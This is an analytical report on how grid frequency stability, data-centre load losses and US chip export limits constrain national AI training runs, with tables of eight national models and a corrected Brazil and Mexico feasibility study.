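On a 50 Hz system that stores 24 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, losing 1 GW changes the frequency at an initial rate of 1 × 50 ÷ (2 × 24), or about 1.04 Hz per second. On a continental system that stores 1,200 gigawatt-seconds, the same loss changes it at about 0.02 Hz per second, which gives operators fifty times as long to respond.

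The first case is close to Ireland's. The island's grid operators allow frequency to change by at most 1 Hz per second and prepare for a sudden loss of up to 900 MW of load. Until recently they kept at least 23 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy on the system, for which the formula gives 0.98 Hz per second after a 900 MW loss, barely within the limit. They have since raised the minimum to 28 gigawatt-seconds, which lowers the rate to 0.80 Hz per second.

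| System | Minimum stored energy (GW-seconds) | Initial rise after losing 1 GW | Largest loss the operator plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island of Ireland | 28 | 0.89 Hz per second | 900 MW of load |
| Great Britain | 120 | 0.21 Hz per second | 1,400 MW of generation, less for load |
| Texas | 100 | 0.30 Hz per second | 2,600 MW of load |

European Union rules require grid operators in continental Europe to prepare for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. The Nordic operators plan for the loss of their largest single plant or cable, about 1,400 MW. Both plans would cover the loss of a 1,000 MW campus, but that loss would exceed Ireland's limit.

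A fast rise in frequency can set off further failures. Ireland has an automatic scheme that disconnects wind farms when the frequency gets too high. Data centres that have dropped off the grid typically return within about a minute, so demand could come back just after the wind farms have disconnected, leaving the grid short of power.

EirGrid simulated a much larger loss than any so far. Data centres in Ireland hold contracts for about 2,000 MW. The simulation removed 1,800 MW of that and a 500 MW export to Great Britain at once, with 23 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored on the grid. Frequency rose at 1.78 Hz per second. The formula gives 2.5 because it describes the first instant, before any equipment responds. Limiting the rise to 0.9 Hz per second required about 60 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. Even then, the grid needed 2.1 GW of unusually fast batteries to avoid disconnecting large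 numbers of generators.

EirGrid concluded that the grid cannot realistically absorb such a loss and that data centres must stay connected through faults. This conclusion suits EirGrid because it puts much of the work on its customers, but research by the Texas grid operator lends support to it. Those studies found that better equipment at the data centres reduced the loss of load more effectively than new devices on the grid.

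### Why data centres disconnect together

The load losses in Virginia came from many separate data centres that reacted to the same fault. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the first large loss in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Protection equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then tried several times to reconnect it, as it normally does in case the fault has cleared. Each attempt restarted the short circuit. The area had six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

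Computers can't tolerate such dips, so data centres have batteries that take over at once. Many sites would have returned to grid power when the voltage recovered. But some had a control that counts disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW.

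Frequency reached only 60.047 Hz because the Virginia grid is part of a system that covers most of eastern North America. On the island of Ireland, the same loss of load would have initially raised the frequency by about 1.3 Hz per second, well above the maximum permitted rate.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A conductor came loose on a 230 kV line, and 2,970 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect from the grid. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts the total loss of load at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has had. That was about 4% of PJM's load at the time, but it equals half the peak demand of the island of Ireland. PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

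US regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for large loads such as data centres by 31 December 2026. These standards won't set a minimum ability to stay connected through a fault; PJM expects a requirement for that in 2027. Under NERC's draft rules, only sites of 50 MW or more with a high-voltage connection would have to register. A typical national training run would use far less power than that. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, recommends that countries set their own requirements for data centres soon instead of waiting for new EU-wide rules.

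Ireland's sudden losses of data-centre demand during grid faults are smaller but growing. A fault in Dublin on 6 June 2026 removed about 480 MW, or 52% of the country's data-centre demand at the time, compared with 74 MW in a January 2022 fault. Ireland's faults so far have each affected only one of the three wires, or phases, in a line. EirGrid estimates that a fault on all three could remove 90% of data-centre demand.

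### When interconnectors help

An alternating-current line between two countries makes their generators turn in step, so both systems share the effects of a sudden loss. Portugal's grid is small, but it is part of the continental system and benefits from the stored energy of generators as far away as Poland.

Ireland's links to Great Britain are direct-current cables, which transfer power but don't synchronize the generators on the two islands. The energy stored in British generators therefore doesn't automatically slow a change in Irish frequency. Operators can set a cable to adjust its flow in an emergency, but in normal operation they limit the three cables to a combined change of 15 MW per minute. At that rate, making up for a 900 MW loss would take an hour.

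The cables help more with a shortage of capacity. Together they can bring in about 1.4 GW if Great Britain has power to spare. It may not have any to spare on a cold, still evening, when wind output can be low on both islands.

Exports increase the demand a grid can lose suddenly. A cable exporting 500 MW acts like a 500 MW load, and a nearby fault could stop the export and disconnect data centres at the same time. EirGrid counts both towards its 900 MW limit on such losses. In June 2026 data-centre demand peaked at about 1,000 MW, and a severe fault could have disconnected 900 MW of it. That left no room under the limit for exports, even if Ireland had wind power to sell.

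### Why training loads swing

A training site can disturb the grid without disconnecting. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain why in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). In each training step, the chips compute separately at close to full power, then exchange results, during which their power use falls almost to idle. Because the chips do this in sync, the dips add up across the site.

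Measurements from a large job on H100 servers showed fluctuations in power draw concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (Hz). Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 Hz, and neighbouring power plants can oscillate against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. Fluctuations at a matching frequency can make these oscillations grow, as regular pushes do with a playground swing. Turbine shafts have natural frequencies from about 7 Hz upwards, where the fluctuations are weaker, but a prolonged match could damage a shaft.

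*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at up to 667 watts per H100, or 67 MW for 100,000 chips. At that rate, the hypothetical 527-chip run would swing by 0.35 MW, which would have no noticeable effect on most grids. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra on 275,000 H100s would swing by 183 MW if every chip dipped at once. For comparison, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations of about 200 MW across the eastern US grid in January 2019. They did no serious harm and stopped when operators shut the plant down.

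Grid engineers can misread these patterns. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), Dominion recorded a steady 0.4 Hz cycle from computing loads and at first mistook it for a stability problem. A faster oscillation, at nearly 15 Hz, lasted about two hours and was a real fault, caused by a data centre's backup power equipment rather than by training.

Choukse and colleagues assess three remedies:

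- **Software** gives the chips extra arithmetic to do whenever their power use drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but wasted energy and took up processor time.
- **Chip settings** on Nvidia's GB200 limit how fast power can change and set a minimum level. With the minimum at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5% in a simulation.
- **Batteries or capacitors in each rack** charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. They waste little energy and can lower the site's peak load, but they cost more and take up space.

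The chip settings can't meet every grid operator's limits. Short peaks can reach 110% of rated power, so a swing of at least 20% remains. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the site would also need one of the other methods. The paper recommends combining rack storage with controls on the chips.

Much of this evidence came from simulations, and the hardware test of the chip settings used an artificial on-off load. Later work is more encouraging. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software smoothing completely removed the training pulses on a large working cluster. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that spreads an almost instant 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. Power swings therefore look solvable for a developer that can pay for the equipment. But smoothing doesn't prevent a site from disconnecting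 during a fault, so the risk of suddenly losing its load remains.

Serving users doesn't produce power swings like those from training, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). In this respect, a small grid could host a large inference site more easily than a training site of the same size.

### Rationing in Ireland and Singapore

Ireland now has to ration the use of existing connections as well as new ones. When the 900 MW limit is at risk, EirGrid can tell data centres to reduce their demand. It has also proposed capping demand at each site that can't yet stay connected through faults, based on the site's highest monthly average in 2025. Sites could exceed their caps briefly, by up to 10% under two of the three options. The regulator had not decided by late June 2026.

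The contracts for 2,000 MW therefore provide less usable power than they appear to. A company that paid for a 100 MW connection and used 50 MW of it in 2025 might be unable to add chips until it upgrades its protection equipment. A new training site could avoid much of this trouble by starting with equipment that stays connected.

Singapore, which has little land and a peak demand of about 8 GW, rations new data centres. The government stopped approving them in 2019, reopened applications through a competition in 2022, and awarded a total of about 80 MW to four operators in 2023. In its 2024 roadmap for the industry, it promised at least 300 MW more. An equal share of the first award would be 20 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. That is ample for a national model, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 300 days.

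### Plans that exceed national grids

The International Energy Agency (IEA) warned in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data-centre plans exceed what some grids can supply. In some of the main growth markets, the planned sites would together need more power than current peak demand (Eastmoney, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the IEA's count of 93 large AI sites worldwide, with a planned capacity of around 50 GW.

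The United Kingdom has a similar backlog. About 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Such totals overstate what developers will build, as the phantom applications in South Korea showed.

Even one very large project could be a problem in Finland or eastern Denmark, which belong to the Nordic system. If a single fault could disconnect a campus of more than about 1.4 GW, its loss would be the largest the Nordic operators have to plan for. They would need to keep more reserves ready in all the countries that share the system, or require the developer to split the campus among separate connections.

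## National training runs measured against the limits

The national training runs that developers have documented are small compared with the old US chip quotas, and none reaches 10 MW. Most draw more than 1 MW, so the lowest grid threshold is the one a national project is most likely to cross. Across eight runs reported in 2025 and 2026, the median was about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of compute, chips equivalent to about 1,100 H100s, and about 1.3 MW of power.

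### Eight models trained from scratch

Four of the eight models are South Korean. The telecoms company SK Telecom and the AI firm Upstage each trained two for a government programme meant to reduce dependence on foreign models. Their figures come from SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and from Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The other four are the two Swiss Apertus models, the German Soofi S, and a European model for all 24 official EU languages, which *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes.

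An asterisk marks a calculated value. Everything else comes from the developers.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | FLOP | Chips | TPP per chip* | Duration | Peak load* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70bn (all) | 15tn | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2,048–4,096 GH200 | 15,824 | About 3 months | 3.8–5.7 MW |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 519bn (33bn) | 10tn | 2.0 × 10^24* | 1,024, later 1,536 H200 | 15,824 | 75 days planned | 2.2 MW |
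| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 688bn (33bn) | 8.5tn | 1.7 × 10^24* | 512 B200 | 36,000 | 70 days | 1.4 MW |
| Solar Open (South Korea) | 102bn (12bn) | 19.7tn | 1.4 × 10^24* | 480 B200 | 36,000 | 3 months planned | 1.3 MW |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | 250bn (15bn) | 12tn | 1.1 × 10^24* | 470 H100* | 15,824 | 90 days* | 0.7 MW |
| Apertus 8B (Switzerland) | 8bn (all) | 15tn | 7.2 × 10^23* | 280 GH200* | 15,824 | 90 days* | 0.4 MW |
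| EuroLLM-22B (EU) | 22.6bn (all) | 4tn | 5.4 × 10^23* | 235 H100* | 15,824 | 90 days* | 0.3 MW |
| Soofi S (Germany) | – | – | 5 × 10^23* | Up to 512 B200 | 36,000 | 50 days | 1.4 MW |

Most of the FLOP figures are 6 × active parameters × tokens. The figure for Soofi S is based on its 253,000 chip-hours, at an assumed 25% of the B200's 16-bit peak. The calculated chip counts are the number of chips each run would need to finish in 90 days. They are based on an assumed 30% utilisation for Solar Open 2 and EuroLLM-22B, and on the 6,960 tokens per second per chip that its developers recorded for Apertus 8B.

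The H200 and GH200 have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the table gives all three the same TPP and a load of 1.4 kW each. The B200 has the same 16-bit peak as the B300. At 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, the figure used earlier for newer hardware, the B200 needs about 2.7 kW.

Apertus 70B used more than five times as many FLOP as the median run, mainly because all of its 70 billion parameters are active, unlike those of a mixture of experts. The Italian EngGPT2 used only 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twentieth of the median. Adding it as a ninth run would lower the median to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the compute of the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter run.

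LG's model K-EXAONE probably belongs in the same range. It has 236 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, according to *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026). To match Apertus 70B's training FLOP, LG would have had to train it on about 49 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as any model in the table was trained on.

The Korean reports also show that A.X K1 used less compute than planned. SK Telecom expected each H200 to deliver 384 trillion operations per second, or 39% of peak, which gave a budget of 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP over 75 days on 1,024 chips. Training used about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the company added 512 chips during the run. If the run kept to its 75 days, utilisation was between 20% and 30%. A.X K2 achieved about 23% of the B200's 16-bit peak, although it trained in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is twice as high. Planners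 of a national run would do better to assume utilisation of 20–30% than 40%.

### The runs against the chip and power lines

The table compares each run's chips with the AI Diffusion Rule's two limits for middle-tier countries. The limits are 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each buyer and 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for each country.

| Run | Total TPP | Share of buyer's yearly allowance | Share of national quota | Peak load |
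|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 64.8 million | 241% | 8.2% | 1–10 MW |
| A.X K1 | 24.3 million | 90% | 3.1% | 1–10 MW |
| A.X K2 | 18.4 million | 69% | 2.3% | 1–10 MW |
| Soofi S | 18.4 million | 69% | 2.3% | 1–10 MW |
| Solar Open | 17.3 million | 64% | 2.2% | 1–10 MW |
| Solar Open 2 | 7.4 million | 28% | 0.9% | Below 1 MW |
| Apertus 8B | 4.4 million | 16% | 0.6% | Below 1 MW |
| EuroLLM-22B | 3.7 million | 14% | 0.5% | Below 1 MW |

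Only Apertus 70B exceeded the allowance, although A.X K1 came close after SK Telecom added its extra chips. South Korea and Germany were in the top tier, so neither limit would have applied to them. Switzerland, where the largest run in the table took place, was in the middle tier, which the rule would have restricted.

Today, no buyer in these countries needs a licence for advanced chips solely because of location. But a local buyer in Brazil or Vietnam would need one even for the few hundred chips used to train EuroLLM-22B.

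Five of the eight runs exceed 1 MW. The other three are the ones with calculated chip counts, and they fall below 1 MW only because the calculation assumes a 90-day run. If Upstage trained Solar Open 2 in 45 days, the load would be about 1.3 MW. No run comes near 100 MW, and even if engineers plan for 2 kW per chip, Apertus 70B stays below 10 MW, at 8.2 MW.

### Apertus in full

Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, according to its developers, who published the code behind the figure. The code adds up the operations in each of the model's 80 layers. Predicting one token takes about 150 billion FLOP, and the backward pass brings the total to about 450 billion. Multiplying that by 15 trillion training tokens gives the developers' figure.

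The code's estimate is slightly high because it counts attention between each token and every other token in the passage, while a language model uses only the earlier ones. Halving the attention count gives about 6.5 × 10^24, between the reported figure and the short formula's 6.3 × 10^24. The reported figure is accurate to within a few per cent and is about two-thirds of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

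Chip time gives a second check. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 723 tokens per second per chip on 4,096 chips, about 33% of peak. At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 5.8 million chip-hours, or 59 days without interruption. The developers put the main run at about 6 million chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives 6.4 million for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters.

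The run still took about three months. It used 2,048 chips for part of that time, and the figure of 6 million chip-hours excludes failures, downtime and the slow early phase. The engineers had to track down faults in the network software, the chip drivers and the Linux kernel before the speed became steady. They estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads.

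That estimate explains an apparent mismatch in the energy figures. *Apertus* puts the run's electricity use at 5 GWh, assuming 560 watts per GH200 module (a graphics chip and a processor in one package). But the 6 million logged chip-hours would use 3.4 GWh at that wattage. The 5 GWh figure matches 4,096 modules running for the full 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours, so it fits a realistic repeat of the run better than the original's logged hours. It excludes cooling.

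The operators capped each module at 660 watts, so the 4,096 modules have a peak load of 2.7 MW, before other equipment and cooling. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), which estimates the footprint of experiments on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, adds 30% for other hardware and uses a PUE of 1.08. The same allowances bring Apertus to 3.8 MW. They may be too high, since a GH200 module already contains its own processor and the Swiss centre cools its machines with lake water. The general figure of 1.4 kW per chip gives 5.7 MW.

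A site under a cap can also sometimes get more training from the same power. The chips were reaching their power limit before their temperature limit, so the engineers switched on a setting that shifts power from the memory to the processing cores. This sped up training without raising the load.

### A run and the machine it shares

The Apertus training run used Alps, a shared supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, rather than chips bought for the project. Alps has 10,752 GH200 modules and also serves weather forecasting, climate research and other sciences. At its largest, the run used 4,096 modules, or 38% of the total. Its 6 million chip-hours were about 6% of what Alps can supply in a year.

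Export licences and grid connections apply to the whole machine. Alps has 170 million TPP in GH200 modules alone, more than six times the old yearly allowance and over a fifth of the national quota. The modules draw 7.1 MW at their power cap, or about 10 MW with the same overheads as before. That is roughly the load at which a site in Brazil or Mexico typically needs its own substation, though the training run alone stays well below it. A country that already has such a machine can train a model like Apertus without new imports or a new connection, but a country that has to build one first faces the limits for the whole machine.

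Sharing Alps with other users complicated the training. Jobs could run for at most 48 hours, so the team chained them together, with each job saving its progress before its time ran out. Other users' work on the shared storage slowed the training until the team moved its data to faster disks. Preparing the training text also overloaded the storage, making it less available to everyone else. Sharing also let the operators move computers between groups of users by changing labels in software, and they lent the project extra computers when a release deadline approached.

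Other countries have used rented or state-supported clusters in a similar way. Soofi S was trained on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich, which opened in February 2026. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, the run lasted from 24 March to 13 May. It used 253,000 chip-hours, an average of about 210 chips at a time, but grid engineers have to plan for the maximum of 512.

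In India, the start-up Sarvam trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch on an H100 cluster owned by the data-centre company Yotta. The government's IndiaAI Mission provided the computing time, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The mission supports twelve organisations and consortia developing models. If they take turns on the same cluster, India needs far fewer chips than if each had its own.

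### Adapting an existing model

A country can also start from a model published by someone else. In continued pretraining, developers train the finished model further on new text, for example in a language it handles badly. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, takes this approach. So does the Indian model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Its developers first extended the vocabulary so that text in Indian languages takes fewer tokens, then trained the new entries separately before training the whole model further.

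The compute developers save by further training an existing model, rather than starting from scratch, depends on how much new text they use. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on one trillion more tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, about 270 H100s could do that in 60 days, drawing 0.4 MW. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take fifteen times as much compute.

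Adaptation can also be a large project. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss team continued training its own two models, which took about 2 million chip-hours and 1.1 GWh. The team gives 5 GWh for the original pretraining, but the logged hours imply 3.4 GWh, about three times the energy of the continued training. Spread over 90 days, 2 million chip-hours would occupy about 930 chips and draw around 1.3 MW, the same as the median run from scratch.

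The logged training also used only part of the project's total allocation of 9 million chip-hours. If that allocation covers version 1.5 alone, as seems likely from the energy figures, then experiments, evaluation, post-training and idle time took more than three times as many chip-hours as the logged runs. A planner who requests only enough chip time for the final run is therefore likely to use it up before that run starts.

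Solar Open 2 falls between the two approaches. Upstage copied 5.7 billion of the model's 250 billion parameters, or 2.3%, from the first Solar Open and set the rest at random. In a test on a slightly smaller model, the copied parameters cut the training needed to reach a certain error level from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. This saved about 9 billion tokens early in training, while the full run used 12 trillion. Unless the saving keeps growing as training continues, it barely changes the total, so the model is listed in the table as trained from scratch.

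Starting from a published model reduces the number of chips a project needs but doesn't remove any licence requirement. The project would also depend on a foreign developer to keep publishing good models, which may defeat part of the purpose of a national model.

### Whether the result is circular

One possible objection to these comparisons is that national runs would be small compared with the limits whatever the countries would have liked to train, because planners choose a model that fits the chips and power they can get.

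The Korean reports support the premise that available computing limits the size of training runs. Upstage had 480 B200s for three months and settled on a model of about 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, because that size would fit those limits. SK Telecom set the size of A.X K1 by calculating how many operations its chips could perform in the time available. For A.X K2, it had about 16.2 trillion tokens of text ready but used only 8.2 trillion in pretraining because the computing budget and schedule did not allow for more. Between the two models, the company's computing capacity fell by about a quarter and the size of the training run fell by about 15%.

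The table is therefore of little use for judging how much computing these countries wanted, but it can still show how much larger the runs could become before they met a limit. If SK Telecom had trained A.X K2 on all 16.2 trillion tokens in the same 70 days, it would have needed about 1,010 B200s and 2.7 MW. That number of chips is a third more than the old allowance for a single buyer but less than 5% of the national quota, and the power is well under 10 MW.

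A run ten times the size of the median, finished in the same time, would need about 11,000 H100-equivalents and 13 MW. In many places it would need its own substation, and it would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, but it would use less than a quarter of the quota. The median run would have to grow about 44-fold to fill the quota and 75-fold to reach 100 MW. The conclusion about the two highest limits holds even if planners have scaled down their runs by a factor of ten. The conclusion about 10 MW holds up to a factor of about seven, and ordinary projects can already reach the two lowest limits.

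Apertus is a partial exception to the sceptic's account, because its developers used well under half of the machine's chips. But they shared the machine with other researchers, and at 4,096 chips the run was already losing about a fifth of its efficiency to communication between chips. Neither of these limits came from export controls or grid capacity.

The same is true in South Korea. The country can import these chips without a destination licence, and 1.4 MW is a small load for a commercial data centre. SK Telecom attributes its choices to a fixed computing budget and a tight schedule of about four months for the whole A.X K1 project. A larger public allocation of chips, or more time, would have allowed a larger run under the same export rules.

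Selection bias is a more serious weakness than circularity. Every country in the table has easy access to American chips, and most are rich. The table includes no runs from Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia or the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates has developed Falcon and K2. A training run would need about the same power anywhere, but access to chips would differ. The table would also omit any laboratory, in Vietnam or Brazil for example, that abandoned its plans while waiting for a licence.

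## The Brazil and Mexico feasibility study, checked and updated

None of the eight runs in the last section took place in Latin America. In a feasibility study from October 2025, Malagon and colleagues concluded that neither export controls nor electricity would prevent Brazil or Mexico from carrying out a similar run. Their conclusion about electricity largely holds, but Brazil now needs US licences for the chips. The run would also cost far more than they calculated, because they assumed that the chips would work about three times as fast as similar chips have in practice.

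### Four scenarios and three limits

The study's model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about two and a half times the median national run. It is based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from late 2024 with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. The abstract describes a run on 10 trillion tokens, which would need only 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP with that many active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

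Malagon and colleagues consider H100s and A100s, and runs of 90 and 150 days. They compare each of the four combinations with three limits:

- 50,000 advanced chips per country, from the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 10 MW of peak load, above which an urban site usually needs its own substation, with 1 MW as the practical limit.
- $52 million for the hardware and the first year of operation. This is the first-year investment in Internet para Todos, a Mexican public programme to extend internet access.

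The feasibility study uses Querétaro in central Mexico and São Paulo in Brazil as reference sites. Local networks in Querétaro's new industrial zones can typically supply 3–5 MW without a high-voltage connection. The study gives 5–15 MW for industrial districts around São Paulo, but it cites a grid document from 2009, so a developer would need to check what is still available.

The table shows the results of the study's formulas for the four scenarios. The costs are the published figures, which are nearly the same for Brazil and Mexico.

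| Scenario | Chips | Peak load | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 349 | 0.41 MW | $13.9 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | 0.25 MW | $8.4 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | 1.51 MW | $32.6 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,344 | 0.91 MW | $19.7 million |

Every scenario needs far fewer than 50,000 chips and far less than 10 MW, and only the 90-day A100 run exceeds 1 MW. Malagon and colleagues therefore conclude that chip and power limits do not constrain the training, and that the choice of hardware matters most because the same training costs more than twice as much on A100s. They also recommend that governments use longer runs to reduce the number of chips they need.

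### Errors in the published figures

The study's text assigns about 350 H100s to the 150-day run, but its formula gives that number for a 90-day run and 210 for a 150-day run. The published peak load of 0.41 MW has the same problem.

The study also wrongly reports that longer schedules significantly reduce total energy use. A 150-day run lasts two-thirds longer than a 90-day run but needs two-fifths fewer chips, so it uses the same total energy. The cost table correctly lists the same electricity bill for both durations, but the text gives about 0.3 GWh for the 150-day H100 run, when the formula gives 0.89 GWh for either duration.

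That 0.89 GWh appears to count a 30% overhead twice, once in an "adjusted" power per chip and again as the PUE. If this was a mistake, it made the estimate more realistic. Applying the overhead once to the H100's 700 watts gives 0.91 kW, less than the 1.05 kW per chip that Latif and colleagues measured at a server, excluding cooling. Applying it twice gives 1.18 kW, closer to the 1.4 kW used in earlier sections.

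The cost table omits Brazil's import tariff. The study assumes a 16% duty in Brazil and none in Mexico, and states that the duty adds several million dollars to large Brazilian projects. Yet the table shows hardware costing slightly less in Brazil. At the study's prices, 349 H100s and their servers would cost $15.0 million in Mexico and $17.4 million in Brazil.

None of these errors moves a scenario across the 50,000-chip, 10 MW or $52 million limit. The most expensive scenario, 2,240 A100s in Brazil, would cost about $41 million with the tariff.

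### How fast the chips would really work

The assumed speed matters much more. Malagon and colleagues start from the H100's 8-bit peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second and assume 55.2% utilisation. This gives each chip a speed of 1,104 trillion operations per second, which is more than its 16-bit peak. They take the utilisation from estimates in a February 2022 survey, which could not have covered 8-bit training on the H100 because the chip was not yet on sale.

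DeepSeek-V3 offers a direct check because its developers did train it largely in 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's technical report puts pretraining at 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed but have slower connections. The calculation is:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

3.29 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

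This is 17% of the 8-bit peak, or 35% of the 16-bit peak, and less than a third of what the study assumes. An H100 cluster might do somewhat better because of its faster connections. But DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good at making their hardware run fast, and the national runs in the last section typically reached only 20–30% of the 16-bit peak.

The next table repeats the study's calculation with 343 trillion operations per second for the H100. It assumes that A100s also reach 35% of their 16-bit peak and keeps the study's prices, power use and electricity tariffs.

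| Scenario | Chips | Peak load | Cost in Mexico | Cost in Brazil, with tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 1,125 | 1.3 MW | $48.5 million | $56.3 million |
| H100, 150 days | 675 | 0.8 MW | $29.2 million | $33.9 million |
| A100, 90 days | 3,570 | 2.4 MW | $56.1 million | $65.1 million |
| A100, 150 days | 2,140 | 1.4 MW | $33.8 million | $39.3 million |

The 90-day H100 run now draws more than 1 MW in both countries, and in Brazil it also costs more than the $52 million ceiling. It would still use about 2% of the old national quota and about an eighth of the 10 MW limit. At either reference site, the local network could probably supply it without a high-voltage connection.

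A longer run solves the cost problem, as Malagon and colleagues argue. Extending the Brazilian run from 90 to about 100 days would bring its cost under the ceiling. The 150-day run is affordable even if utilisation falls to 25% of the 16-bit peak. At that utilisation, it would need about 940 H100s and cost $47 million in Brazil. It would also draw about 1.1 MW, so the developer might still have to wait for a transformer.

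The correction greatly weakens the study's finding that a training run on A100s costs more than twice as much as one on H100s. The study treats an H100 as more than six times as fast as an A100 because it compares the H100's 8-bit peak with the A100's 16-bit peak. On DeepSeek's evidence the ratio is closer to three, and the study's price for an H100 is also almost three times that of an A100. The A100 run therefore costs about 16% more in this calculation. If A100s reached 40% of their peak, the hardware would cost the same, but they would still draw more power and need the same US licences.

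These costs also include the full price of a machine that would last for years, although they cover only one run. Renting the chips for the corrected 90-day run would cost about $4.9 million at $2 per chip-hour. The $52 million ceiling is also arbitrary. The Brazilian government plans to spend about three times that amount on its AI supercomputer, and the Mexican government about six times, although both machines will serve many users.

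### The export limit the study tested

Malagon and colleagues concluded from the 50,000-chip quota that middle-income countries could import the hardware without triggering export restrictions. The quota was already a poor test of US policy when the study appeared, because BIS had announced five months earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule has since repealed the quota. Their conclusion still holds for Mexico, as long as the buyer has no Chinese parent and the use of the chips raises no other concern.

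In Brazil, a local laboratory would now very likely need a licence for the 675 H100s of the cheaper run, while a US-headquartered company would not. Mexico is not on the list of restricted countries in C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026).

Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that BIS names no Brazilian company and presents no specific evidence of chips diverted through Brazil. BIS may have evidence it can't publish, but Brazilian buyers have no specific accusation to answer. The rule also works against Redata, Brazil's incentive scheme for data centres, because a Brazilian company that qualifies could still have to wait for a licence that its American competitor doesn't need.

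By 17 November the Brazilian government was assessing the effect of the restriction, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The government is probably most concerned about the supercomputer it was about to buy.

### Brazil's tender

President Lula announced on 20 August 2026 that the machine will go to a science park in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte. *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026) reports that the government chose the region partly to reduce inequality in access to technology and partly for its plentiful renewable energy. The state leads Brazil in wind power. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) will run the project, and companies, universities and public bodies will be able to train models on the machine.

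The planned speed is 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10^18 operations per second. The announcement gives neither a number format nor a power draw, so the machine's size is uncertain by at least a factor of two:

| If the speed refers to | H100-equivalents | Approximate load | Time for the study's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 7,300 | 9–10 MW | 16 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3,600 | 4–5 MW | 32 days |

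The power loads assume 1.2–1.4 kW per H100-equivalent, and the training times assume that the run uses the whole machine at 30% of its 16-bit peak. On either reading, Brazil would have more than enough computing power for the study's model. The load would exceed 1 MW and could come close to 10 MW.

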